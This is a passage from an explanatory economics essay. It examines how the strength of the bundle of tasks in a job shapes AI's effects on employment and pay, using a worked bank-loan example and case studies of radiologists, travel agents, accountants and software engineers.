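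Garicano expects a more abrupt change, with a long period in which nobody notices much and then "something major" in one profession. That would require many firms to reach their cut-offs at about the same time. A change in the law could cause this, as could software that lowers the unbundling cost everywhere at once, such as standardised interfaces. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, such interfaces reorganise jobs in jumps, while smooth technological progress usually changes the content of jobs gradually. If this is right, a common format for passing a client's file between AI and staff might matter more to bank managers than another small improvement in how well AI reads accounts.

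Customer support also shows how much the outcome depends on the unbundling cost. In the Epoch AI interview, Garicano named it among the areas where companies are likely to remove humans early, because so many questions are repetitive. A few months later, in *The task is not the job*, he used the firm in Hangzhou to show why human agents remain indispensable. Both can be true, because companies differ in how often a routine call turns into a delicate one. Customer support is therefore too broad a category for a single forecast.

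### What the two-task model leaves out

A firm can either keep a two-task job whole or split it in one place. Real jobs have more tasks and so more places to split. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* notes that a sequence of *n* tasks can be divided into jobs in 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> ways, which is two for two tasks and 512 for ten.

When a job has more tasks, AI can also take several at once. Suppose a firm could save $8 per customer by giving AI one task and another $8 by giving it a second, and that handing over either one would require an $11 briefing for whoever does the rest. Neither is worth handing over alone, so a researcher who examined the tasks one at a time would call each of them safe. But if one briefing covers both tasks, the firm spends $11 to save $16, and the worker loses both.

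The example also treats the unbundling cost as separate from the effects of assistance, but the two may be linked. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, AI that lowers the skill a job requires makes it cheaper to pay one person for a broad job. It also makes it cheaper to have that person wait while someone else finishes the previous task, so the firm has less reason to avoid hand-offs. The first effect favors broader jobs and the second favors narrower ones, and the model does not predict which will prevail overall.

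The arithmetic also leaves out any improvement in the service. The manager who saves 12 minutes on the accounts could spend them with the owner of the bakery and learn something that changes the loan. EIG's essay describes a similar case, a lawyer who no longer spends hours reviewing routine documents and has more time to understand what her client wants. If clients will pay for better service, assistance is worth more than the time it saves, and the firm has a stronger reason to keep the job's tasks together.

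Sometimes customers, rather than employers, decide to give a task to AI. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* finds that content writing makes up 14.5% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations but only about 1.3% of job postings on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The paper suggests that people may now use ChatGPT for drafts they would otherwise have commissioned. It also finds that postings for AI-related work more often combine tasks that clients seldom requested together before, and a model with two fixed tasks can't represent these new combinations.

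It also can't represent work that nobody did before. Garicano's earlier paper on superabundant AI includes such work through what he calls the "packaging cost" of turning a messy need into a task AI can attempt. Someone has to specify the job, supply the right data, verify the result and make it safe to pay for. If this costs less than the AI's work is worth, firms keep creating new tasks, and in that model this helps keep people employed.

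Much of the packaging cost looks like the unbundling cost, since a bank that wants to separate the accounts from the meeting also has to specify the task, supply the data and check the result. Yet in the earlier paper a lower packaging cost benefits workers, while in the newer one a lower unbundling cost threatens strong bundles. The papers are consistent because the earlier one is about new work and the newer one is about work that people already do. If a bank could hand accounts to AI more cheaply, it might split its managers' jobs and also start lending to businesses that were previously too small to be worth an hour of staff time.

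## What happens to employment and pay

A bank that splits its relationship managers' jobs needs less of their time per loan, but it can also charge less for loans and so may sell more of them. Garicano and colleagues therefore expect job losses in weak bundles only once demand is inelastic enough.

Imas explains the condition with a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten, and customers still want only ten calculators a day at the lower price, the firm fires nine people. If customers want 200, it hires ten more. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. When wages are the firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, the dividing line between hiring and firing is an elasticity of one.

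### Hours of work at the bank

AI and the separation of a job's tasks both cost money, so the dividing line for the bank's managers is higher than one. In the made-up example, a loan took one hour of a manager's time and cost $40 before AI. Suppose the unbundling cost, *h*, is only $2, for software and the occasional mistake. Splitting the job then cuts the cost of a loan to $26 and the human work in it to half an hour. At a second bank, *h* is still $11, so the manager keeps both tasks and works with an assisting AI. Each of her loans costs $33 and takes her 0.8 hours.

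Suppose also that the wage stays at $40 an hour, that clients pay a fee equal to the cost of the loan, and that the elasticity, *ε*, is the same at every price. Total hours of work, compared with the time before AI, are then

0.5 × (26/40)<sup>−*ε*</sup> if the bank splits the job

0.8 × (33/40)<sup>−*ε*</sup> if AI assists the manager

The first number in each line is the human time per loan, and the rest is the growth in the number of loans.

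| Elasticity | Loans, job split | Hours, job split | Loans, AI assists | Hours, AI assists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +24% | −38% | +10% | −12% |
| 1 | +54% | −23% | +21% | −3% |
| 2 | +137% | +18% | +47% | +18% |
| 3 | +264% | +82% | +78% | +42% |

Splitting the job leaves employment unchanged if the elasticity of demand is about 1.6, because human time per loan falls by 50% but the fee falls by only 35%. If the AI were free, the fee would drop to $22 and the break-even elasticity to about 1.16. So once a bank has split the job, a further fall in the price of AI raises employment there, although it also gives other banks a reason to split.

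The manager's hours also fall when demand is inelastic, but by much less because her bundle is strong. Her break-even point is a demand elasticity of about 1.16. Bundle strength matters most at elasticities between 1.16 and 1.6, where the split job loses hours while the whole job gains them.

When the elasticity of demand is above about two, the ranking reverses, and the bank that splits the job employs people for more hours than the bank that doesn't, because its lower fee attracts many more clients. In this example, bundling is "a force that protects jobs", as the abstract calls it, only when elasticity is below that level, because bundling also keeps the service expensive.

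These elasticities have to describe the whole market. A single bank that cuts its fee from $40 to $26 will take clients from its competitors, so it might hire more people even if small businesses as a group hardly borrow more. The competitors' managers would lose that work. A worker could see her own employer grow and wrongly conclude that AI was creating jobs in her occupation.

The bank also has to pass on the saving to borrowers. If it had no competitors and left the fee at $40, it would sell no extra loans, and hours would fall by 50% in the split job and by 20% in the whole one, whatever the elasticity.

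### Where demand is elastic

Garicano gave examples of both kinds of demand in a podcast interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. Farming became far more productive, but people can eat only so much, so farms needed fewer workers. But in the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for the engines. Garicano expects demand for health care and energy to grow in the same way. If AI made medical scans cheap enough, he says, we might all have a whole-body scan every six months.

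This seems plausible for scans, but the effect on a job depends on the elasticity of demand for the service the worker helps to sell. Demand for scans may be elastic while demand for setting broken bones isn't, since cheaper treatment doesn't lead to more fractures. Workers in one occupation can also sell several services with different elasticities. A forecast for health care as a whole therefore isn't enough to predict what will happen to a particular job in it.

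AI can also reduce demand directly. When Garicano's dishwasher broke, his household sent a photograph to ChatGPT, which identified a stuck part that they then removed themselves. Repairers lost the job without any change in their prices. The elasticity calculation leaves this out because it assumes that customers keep buying from the same kind of business and respond only to its prices. If small-business owners used AI to find money without a bank, managers would lose hours even at an elasticity of two, and a strong bundle would help them only if owners still wanted what managers provide.

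### Workers' share of revenue

The abstract also says that bundling protects workers' share of "downstream revenue", which presumably means what customers pay for the finished service, not what the bank pays for AI. Before AI, the whole $40 fee went to the manager. After the split, $20 of the $26 fee goes to the person who takes the meeting, or about 77%. In the strong bundle, $32 of the $33 fee goes to the manager, or 97%. Garicano says that in a weak bundle "labor loses share", while in a strong one the human sells the full service and keeps most of the money.

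This share affects employment because, at a fixed wage, total hours depend only on the bank's revenue and the share of it that goes to workers. When the elasticity is one, higher sales offset lower fees, so revenue stays the same. Hours then fall by the same percentage as workers' share, which is 23% in the split job and 3% in the whole one.

At other elasticities revenue changes too, so a smaller share for workers doesn't have to mean less work. Serôdio makes this point about the whole economy, where labour's share of output can fall without a fall in employment if output grows enough. The share is also an incomplete measure of workers' incomes. In the example, workers in the split job get 77% of revenue instead of 100%, but at an elasticity of three they earn 82% more in total than before AI. Workers in the strong bundle get 97% of revenue but earn only 42% more.

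The exact fall in hours also depends on what the unbundling cost consists of. If the $2 pays a colleague for three minutes spent reading the AI's summary, workers' share after the split is 85%, and hours fall by 32% at an elasticity of 0.5. If the $2 is instead the loss from mistakes and angry clients, none of it pays for work, and hours fall by 38%.

These percentages are also a poor guide to labour's share of national income. The $4 the bank pays for autonomous AI goes to an AI company, which spends some of it on its own employees. If the bank keeps the fee at $40, its owners take the saving, so workers' share drops to 50% after the split and 80% with assistance. Bundling still protects workers in that case, but their share also depends heavily on competition between banks.

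### How a narrower job can pay less

The example so far has kept the wage at $40 for simplicity, but the wage would probably change. Garicano argues that breaking up a job lowers its pay by letting more people do it. According to Markus' Academy's summary of his July talk, when AI leaves only the shell of a job, the supply of such jobs grows and "worker rents" collapse. A rent here is the part of someone's pay above what would be enough to keep them in the job. Coy, reporting on the same talk, specifies that wages fall when AI takes the part of the job that used to require real expertise.

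The bank's manager may earn $40 an hour because few people can both analyse accounts and handle clients. Suppose many people who earn $30 an hour elsewhere are just as good with clients but can't read a balance sheet. They can't compete with her while the job combines both tasks. Once the job is split, they can, and the bank no longer has a reason to pay anyone more than about $30 an hour to meet clients. She loses her rent of $10 an hour, even though she is as good at both tasks as before.

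The lower wage also reduces the bank's costs, so the fee falls again, from $26 to $21. This changes the employment figures.

| Split job | Hours, elasticity 0.5 | Hours, elasticity 2 | Total pay, elasticity 0.5 | Total pay, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage stays at $40 | −38% | +18% | −38% | +18% |
| Wage falls to $30 | −31% | +81% | −48% | +36% |

At an elasticity of two, the occupation grows by 81%, and everyone in it earns a quarter less per hour than managers did before. Employment statistics would show a boom, but the managers who had spent years learning to read accounts would probably consider themselves worse off.

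Garicano's most extreme example is driving. He told Mounk that once cars can drive themselves, the supply of drivers is in effect infinite and "the wage floor collapses". AI does the whole job, so no tasks are left for drivers to compete for.

He is more hopeful about jobs in which a human task remains. He said that if machines do 99 of 100 tasks and the last one requires a person, that person is the scarce resource and captures the income. Mounk replied that this depends on how many people can do the last task. If a thousand people must supervise the world's self-driving cars and a million are able to, the wage will be low, because each supervisor is easy to replace. If only ten people are good enough, they will be rich, but the work will employ only those ten. Mounk is right, and his point applies directly to weak bundles, where the remaining task needs a person by definition but that person's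 pay still depends on how many others can do it.

### When a narrower job pays more

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, studied how pay changed when earlier automation removed tasks from jobs. Their model also treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, and every worker must be able to do all those that machines don't. If automation removes the most demanding task, less qualified people can enter and pay falls, as in Garicano's argument. If it removes the simple tasks, the remaining job is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises.

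They tested this on 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had been removed or added, and estimated how much expertise each task required from how rare and specialised the words in its description were. The result can be illustrated with two kinds of clerk, both of whom did a lot of routine work that computers took over.

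| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over the simple bookkeeping that accounting clerks did and left them the problems that required specialist knowledge. The number of accounting clerks fell by 31% and their pay rose by 39%. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more expert work, such as computing prices, and left the counting, stocking and weighing. The number of inventory clerks almost tripled and their pay fell by 13%.

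The case of the accounting clerks is evidence that a weak bundle need not lower pay. Garicano classifies their recording and reconciling as a weak bundle, and he seems right about employment, but the average pay of the clerks who remained rose. Some of that rise may be because the lowest-paid clerks left. But across all 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson found that those that lost tasks tended to shrink without a decline in pay. The difficulty of the lost tasks, compared with the rest of the job, mattered separately from their number. Similarly, in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, pay depends on a job's most expert task.

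It is less certain why the number of accounting clerks fell. In Autor and Thompson's model, the number of people who can do the job limits employment, and they assume an elasticity above one. They acknowledge it is also plausible that the clerks became so productive that customers needed no more of what they produced, which would be the demand condition of *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*. Employment would fall in the same way under both explanations, so employment figures alone can't show which is right. Rising pay fits the first explanation better, since a shortage of customers would normally push wages down.

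The bank example shows why scarcity and demand both matter. Suppose this time that only the current managers can run the client meeting, and that none of them leaves or cuts her hours. With half-hour meetings, they can now handle twice as many loans. At an elasticity of two, clients will take that many loans if the fee is about $28.30, which allows a wage of about $44.60 an hour. The managers get a raise even though AI now does half their job. At an elasticity of 0.5, the fee would have to fall to $10 before clients took twice as many loans. This would leave $8 an hour for the managers, and most of them would find other work before their wage fell that far.

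A narrower job can also pay more because the worker does it better. Imas's essay with Soumitra Shukla borrows a model in which the value of the output is the quality of each task multiplied together. Suppose the manager's work on a task scores 10 if she spends all her time on it and 5 if she spends half. If she splits her time between accounts and clients, she produces 5 × 5 = 25. If an AI takes over the accounts and scores only 3, she can give all her time to clients, and the output rises to 3 × 10 = 30, even though the AI is worse at the accounts than she was. Imas and Shukla call this the focus effect, and they expect the manager's higher productivity usually to raise her wage. EIG likewise suggests that the tasks left to people can become more valuable when they determine how good the service is.

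The focus effect depends on the bank letting her spend as long on each loan as before, as she does in the focus example, where the client gets a better meeting. In the $26 calculation, the bank instead halves the human time per loan, and the client gets the same meeting as before. A bank whose clients care mostly about the fee will choose the cheaper service.

AI may affect workers in the same occupation quite differently. Freund and Mann argue in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* that when AI takes over a task, the remaining tasks matter more, so the effect on a worker's wage depends on all of their skills. For example, one bank manager may be brilliant with numbers and clumsy with people, while another on the same salary is the reverse. If AI takes over the accounts, the first becomes a below-average manager, though the occupation's average pay might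 not change at all.

In *Unbundling jobs*, Richardson and Wang used payroll data from the company ADP to study pay for tasks in information technology jobs. They found that design and evaluation go with higher pay, and maintenance and monitoring with lower pay. This suggests that a technician left to judge an AI's designs would earn more than one left to watch the system for faults. But these estimates come from jobs in which people mostly still do a mixture of tasks. If thousands of technicians moved into evaluation at once, it might no longer pay so well.

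### Pay can fall without unbundling

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, find that pay and employment can move separately. In US data, going from an occupation near the bottom of the exposure ranking to one near the top is associated with 4.9% lower wages and no detectable change in employment. This would fit with jobs having become narrower and easier to enter. But exposure doesn't measure whether anyone split the jobs, and AI can lower pay in at least one way while the job stays whole.

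*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026), which shares an author, Jin Li, with *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, describes how AI can force employers to offer bigger rewards for excellent work. Employers often can't write effort into a contract, so they motivate people with pay above the minimum that would attract them. AI reduces the effort needed for all work, but reduces it more for satisfactory work than for excellent work. Suppose an employee used to need $10 to compensate her for the effort of excellent work and $6 for satisfactory work, and AI reduces these amounts to $8 and $1. Doing only satisfactory work now saves her $7 worth of effort, up from $4. The employer therefore has to offer a bigger reward for excellent work, even though it has become easier.

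Some employers will decide that a well-paid job demanding high effort isn't worth keeping, and will replace it with a badly paid, less demanding one. In the model, they may do so even when the original job creates more value in total. Workers can also bring this change about themselves, because if they are free to use AI without asking, they use it even where the eventual outcome is worse for them and for the firm.

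An employee can lose her pay premium even if she keeps every task in her job. An adviser who uses AI to write briefs for a minister might keep both the writing and the discussion, with her bundle as strong as ever, and still find that the ministry now pays only for adequate briefs. The strong bundle described in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* protects her from being reduced to a residual task, but not from this loss.

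### Noah Smith's forecast

In Noahpinion, Noah Smith turns the demand condition into a sequence, with plenty of weak-bundle work at first and a decline later. The abstract gives the condition but no timing or order. If the elasticity is the same at every price, as in the table of hours above, Smith's sequence doesn't occur. A weak-bundle occupation with an elasticity of 0.5, for example, loses work from the start. His sequence requires demand that starts out elastic and becomes less elastic as the price falls, which is a common and often reasonable assumption.

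Suppose the bank arranges 100 loans a week at a fee of $40 each, and every $1 cut in the fee brings in five more loans a week. AI gradually takes over more of the work and, to keep the example simple, costs nothing.

| Human time per loan | Fee | Loans per week | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $40 | 100 | 100 |
| 45 minutes | $30 | 150 | 112.5 |
| 30 minutes | $20 | 200 | 100 |
| 15 minutes | $10 | 250 | 62.5 |

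The elasticity starts at two and falls to one when the fee is $30, and employment peaks at that point. After that, every improvement in AI reduces employment. A manager who had seen employment rise in the first stage would have had good reason to feel safe. New uses for the service could postpone the decline, as they did for coal, so even in this case it is hard to predict when the decline will begin.

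Smith also argues that companies will want more generalists. AI's strengths and weaknesses are uneven and keep changing, so companies can't know which tasks they will need people for next year. He expects them to hire people who can learn what AI does badly and do that work themselves, much as large Japanese companies moved their "salarymen" between personnel, accounting and product design. He concedes that this system may have contributed to Japan's low white-collar productivity, but thinks it could make more sense when AI supplies the expertise.

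This part is Smith's own. According to the paper's abstract, weak bundles lead to narrower jobs, not broader ones. A generalist could still be useful if bundles are weak, because she can take whichever task AI leaves over in a given year. But if nobody can tell in advance where the AI will fail, the firm can't cheaply give some tasks to the AI and the rest to a specialist. Garicano says this kind of unpredictability is one of the things that make a bundle strong. So the people Smith has in mind for weak-bundle work may be doing strong-bundle jobs that don't have names yet.

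Smith expects these generalists to be valuable because they know one company's people and systems. Losing them would hurt the company, but they would have less to offer other employers. A generalist who knows whom to call when the payroll software fails may therefore find it harder than an accountant with a rare skill to get a better salary from a competitor, and may have to rely on her own employer to recognize her value.

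## Radiologists, travel agents, accountants and software engineers

Machines have done part of the work in these four occupations for years. The theory predicts that strong bundles stay whole and that weak ones become narrower jobs, which employ fewer workers if demand is inelastic enough.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." According to Chicago Booth Review, he thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten.

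Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in the decade after Hinton's prediction. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from the year before. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton has since said he was talking only about image analysis.

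A radiologist looks for abnormalities in scans, checks them against the patient's history, decides how urgent they are, tells the other doctors the findings and signs the report. Some also teach or carry out procedures. Kay Wu (2026) writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that AI now detects abnormalities, measures tumours, moves urgent scans up the queue and sometimes drafts an interpretation. In almost all of these tasks AI assists the doctor, who still reads the scan and is responsible for the report.

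Supporters of the bundling explanation point to the work radiologists do besides reading scans. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of three hospitals, in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader objected that the other 64% included meals, as well as teaching and procedures that many radiologists never do, so a typical radiologist probably spends most of the working day on scans. That seems right, and it affects how many more scans would be needed to keep radiologists busy. If AI halved the reading time, a radiologist who spends 36% of her day reading would need 18% less time per scan, so 22% more scans would fill her day. If she spends 60% of her day reading, it would take 43% more.

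Remote reading fits this explanation less well, because hospitals already send many scans to radiologists elsewhere who never meet the patient. In Garicano's example, a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient, but hospitals evidently give up that benefit when it suits them.

Reading the scan itself may be harder to divide up. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* describes a demonstration in which an AI system for arm fractures found a break in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away in the neighbouring bone, which the company hadn't trained it on. Most radiology models look for a single finding in a single type of image, according to Works in Progress, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital they weren't developed for. A radiologist has to notice whatever is wrong, so handing over one finding saves her little time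 if she still has to look at the whole image. A model that looked for everything at once would remove this protection for her job.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, goes further and suggests that the model of jobs as bundles of tasks may be "incomplete". In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he says he knows of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI, yet their numbers keep growing. He suspects that most people would deny that their own job could be split into well-defined tasks, and that they think other jobs could be because they know less about them.

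The missed fracture suggests one answer, that "notice anything unusual" is also a task, though nobody has turned it into a benchmark. Narayanan's point is still a difficulty for Garicano, Li and Wu. A hospital can't take a task out of a job if nobody can describe it. One could count the effort of describing it as part of the unbundling cost, which would make radiology a very strong bundle. But if the residual task can be something nobody can name, the theory can explain the survival of any job.

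Regulation is a simpler explanation. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed doctor does the final read. The Food and Drug Administration holds autonomous software to a much higher standard than software that assists a doctor, including proof that it will reject scans it can't read reliably. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, and one insurer calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor, is an exception. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage and whose pictures are sharp enough, and its maker covers the liability, much as Doctronic does in Utah.

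The number of radiologists has grown, which neither bundling nor regulation explains, so demand for scans must have risen. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage would have raised demand even without AI, but cheaper or faster scans can also raise it. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one in Vancouver found that its radiologists became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. In America, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and according to Works in Progress, no radiologists lost their jobs. An increase of that size would fill the radiologist's day in either version of the earlier calculation.

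The three explanations are compatible. Bundling or regulation may keep a person in the job, while demand determines how many such people hospitals need. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* points out that the supply of radiologists is artificially limited, so weaker demand might reduce their pay without reducing their number. Their pay has risen, which helps to confirm the demand explanation. Bundling and regulation are much harder to tell apart, because the same federal rules apply across the country. A country that let AI sign reports by itself would provide a better test.

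The same essay argues that radiology is a poor guide to other jobs. Its author checked a random sample of ten AI radiology products and found none that patients could legally use themselves. Only one had a billing code, and doctors could bill for it only in combination with human work. A radiologist's customers can't legally use a machine instead, and a hospital that tried to replace her would risk a lawsuit. Few copywriters or customer-service agents have similar protection, so the essay is right that we can learn little about their prospects from radiology alone.

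### Travel agents

Travel agents had much less legal protection. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents* lists their tasks, which include finding out what clients want, planning tours, looking up fares, making bookings, explaining visa rules and rearranging trips when plans change. Websites took over fare searches and bookings. These tasks were easy to separate from the rest because a traveller who knows where she wants to go can buy a ticket without telling anyone about her trip. Advice on an unusual destination depends more on knowing the client, and nobody can predict which clients will be stranded at an airport and need their trips rearranged.

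Garicano cites Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics, who found that travel agent employment is more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. The decline is smaller in FRED's *Employment for Administrative and Support and Waste Management and Remediation Services* (2026), a government series that covers everyone working at travel agencies.

| Year | People working at US travel agencies |
|---|---|
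| 1997 (peak) | 191,600 |
| 2000 | 185,200 |
| 2010 | 92,600 |
| 2019 | 107,000 |
| 2021 | 68,900 |
| 2025 | 93,800 |

By this count employment is 51% below its peak, so Tedeschi presumably used different data. The timing is more interesting than the exact size. Half the jobs disappeared between 2000 and 2010, but apart from the pandemic there has been little change since. This fits Garicano's account, in which the internet took the part that was easy to separate and left a smaller, stronger job. (Some people see a boom. The Hustle's *Travel agents are back in business* reports that the number of travel agents on LinkedIn rose by 63% between 2024 and 2025. Agency employment fell by 4% that year, so many of the new agents may be people who sell trips on the side.)

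The decline had other causes besides websites. Alderson notes that in 1995 US airlines drastically cut the commissions that had provided 60% of the average agent's revenue. They may have done so partly because they expected to sell tickets online, though he finds it hard to say how much this influenced them. Employment kept rising for another two years. The steepest falls came in 2002, 2009 and 2020, which were all bad years for travel, but that can't explain why the jobs lost in the 2000s never came back.

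Writers also disagree about whether the travel agent's job was a bundle. Sigelman, in *How the Internet Rewired Work*, says that travel agents had one core task, booking. If so, the internet automated a one-task job, and the theory of bundles adds nothing. But more than 90,000 people still work at travel agencies, decades after their customers learned to book for themselves, so the job must have included something else that people would pay for.

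Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano concludes that the surviving agents earn more because the machine "left them the strong" part of the job. They moved upmarket, charged planning fees and joined networks that offer clients upgrades.

A reader of Silicon Continent suspected that the worst-paid agents had left, which could easily have produced this rise. Suppose ten agents in 2000 earned, on average, 87% of the private-sector figure. Six of them earn 79% and later leave the business, while the other four earn 99% throughout. The average rises from 87% to 99%, the whole of the observed increase, even though no agent's earnings have risen relative to those of other workers.

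The reader also suggested that the survivors might have lost out. If the six who left had earned 75% and the four who stayed had earned 105%, the average in 2000 would again have been 87%. The survivors' earnings could then have fallen from 105% to 99%, and the published average would still have risen 12 points.

The planning fees are some evidence that the work changed, but the agents who could charge them were probably better paid to begin with. Weekly earnings also rise if people work longer hours, and travel agencies employ managers and technicians as well as agents. Somebody would have to follow the same agents over time to find out whether those who stayed in the job gained. Until then, the travel agent case supports the theory's prediction about employment much better than it supports Garicano's claim about pay.

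### Accountants and bookkeeping clerks

In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated a 94% chance of automation for accountants and auditors and 98% for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. The two groups work with the same records and got almost the same score, so they make a better comparison than radiologists and travel agents.

| | Accountants and auditors | Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks |
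|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1,579,800 (2024) | 1,532,400 (2025) |
| Projected change over the next ten years | +5% | −6% |
| Median annual pay, May 2024 | $81,680 | $49,210 |
| Median annual pay, May 2025 | $83,680 | $50,670 |

These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* and *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. Frey and Osborne were thinking of "perhaps a decade or two", so that period isn't quite over, but an occupation with 1.6 million jobs is not about to vanish. The clerks aren't either, although their numbers are shrinking.

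Software has automated much of the work of bookkeeping clerks, who enter transactions, assign them to accounts, produce reports and reconcile differences. Accountants keep records too, but they also examine statements for errors and fraud, work out taxes, advise managers and explain their findings in person. Garicano considers the clerk's work a weak bundle and the accountant's a strong one. The accountant applies tax law to a particular client, signs an audit that a bank will rely on, and carries the legal risk.

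The law protects only some accountants in this way. An accountant who files a report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission has to be a certified public accountant, but certification is often optional for other accountants. Someone who prepares budgets inside a company may never sign anything for a regulator. So licensing is a weaker explanation for accountants than for radiologists, and the case for bundling is stronger.

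The projections are weak evidence for the theory because they are forecasts, and the reasons behind them have more to do with demand than with bundles. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects fewer clerks because software lets fewer people do "the same amount of work", which assumes that demand won't grow enough to compensate. It also expects accountants' routine tasks to be automated, but it expects a growing economy, international trade and complicated tax rules to increase demand for accountants. If trade slowed and governments simplified their taxes, the number of accountants might fall without their bundle weakening.

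The theory's prediction about the clerks' work doesn't quite fit either. A weak bundle should become a narrower job, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects clerks to do more analysis and to advise clients on how to become more efficient, which is much like an accountant's work. The clerks' median pay rose by 3.0% in the year to May 2025, and the accountants' by 2.4%. One year is little evidence, but there is no sign in it that clerks' pay is collapsing, which is consistent with the long-run rise that Autor and Thompson found.

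Frey and Osborne's score for travel agents was only 9.9%, according to AI Job Watch's *Travel Agents*. This was reasonable for what was left of the job by 2013, when they made the forecast, because agency employment was 96,000 that year and 93,800 in 2025. Eldred, in *What the Decline of Travel Agents Could Mean*, finds the low score odd because the number of agents had fallen by 38% between the start of the dot-com bubble and 2016, but most of that decline came before 2013. The score for accountants, however, looks wrong.

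### Software engineers

Software engineers are the hardest to classify because people disagree about what their job was before AI. In Noahpinion, Noah Smith writes that engineers used to spend much of their time writing code and now mostly check and maintain code written by AI. Companies that in 2025 hired people for how well they wrote code had to judge them in 2026 on how well they checked it. Several engineers replied that he had misunderstood their work. One said that engineers define and solve problems, and that coding was incidental to this, as the drafting table was to mechanical engineering. Another compared AI to nail guns, which didn't turn carpenters into inspectors.

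If Smith is right, the bundle was weak. Code is unusually easy to hand over, because one person can write down what a program should do and another can test whether it does. Companies had also split the work long before AI. US statistics distinguish software developers, who design programs, from computer programmers, who mainly write and test code, and from testing specialists.

If his critics are right, the bundle is strong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists many tasks for developers, such as finding out what users need, planning how a system's parts will fit together and keeping it running. It adds that writing code "is not their primary responsibility". The tasks probably have spillovers too, since an engineer who built a payment system knows where to look when payments fail.

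| Occupation | Jobs | Projected change over ten years | Median annual pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,717,800 (2025) | +10% | $135,980 |
| Quality assurance analysts and testers | 187,600 (2025) | +6% | $104,300 |
| Computer programmers | 121,200 (2024) | −6% | $100,390 |

The figures for programmers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* and from Wagedex, a website that compiles official pay data. As with clerks and accountants, the narrow job is declining while the broad one is growing. Programmers' median pay rose by 16% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5% for the median occupation. AI can't explain the whole gap, because the comparison starts before AI could write much useful code.

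About 85% of the people in these three occupations are developers. If it had been easy to separate the coding from the rest of the work, one might expect companies to have hired more programmers and fewer developers, who cost a third more. The high share of developers is some evidence for a strong bundle, though job titles in software are imprecise and many developers spend their days writing code.

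None of these figures can settle the question, because the latest count of developers is for 2025, before the change in hiring that Smith dates to 2026, and the projection of 10% growth rests on expected demand for AI products, robotics, connected devices and security. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* cites a 2024 study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who found that employment and earnings fell among freelancers in categories more exposed to generative AI. That result is a poor guide to engineers on a company's payroll, because anyone who hires a freelancer has already separated that work from the jobs of their own staff.

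Both classifications could be correct for different engineers. A contractor who turns detailed specifications into code has a weak bundle, and AI can do most of her job. An engineer who decides what a hospital's record system should do, and is called when it breaks, has a stronger one. A company could find out which kind it employs by having some engineers check AI-written code for systems they designed and others check AI-written code for systems they have never seen. If both groups found the same number of mistakes, checking would be a separate task that the company could give to lower-paid workers such as testers, who currently earn 23% less than developers.

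Alderson expects software engineering to follow the travel agents, with the survivors moving upmarket, but in less than the ten years it took the agents. An objection that another reader of Silicon Continent made to Garicano's theory in general might explain why. The reader argued that a bundle is strong only until its tasks become easy to separate, and that AI that remembers context between sessions would make this easy. Software is especially exposed because much of what an engineer knows about a system is already in its code and documentation. An AI that could absorb all of that might also do the design and repairs, so the company could replace the engineer without splitting the job.

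### How much four cases can prove

Radiologists are a good counterexample to the claim that an occupation must shrink if AI can do many of its tasks. The four cases also show that occupations with similar scores can fare quite differently, and that an occupation can survive at half its former size after losing its main task. They can't show that bundling caused these outcomes, because law, demand and the limits of the technology could have produced much the same results.

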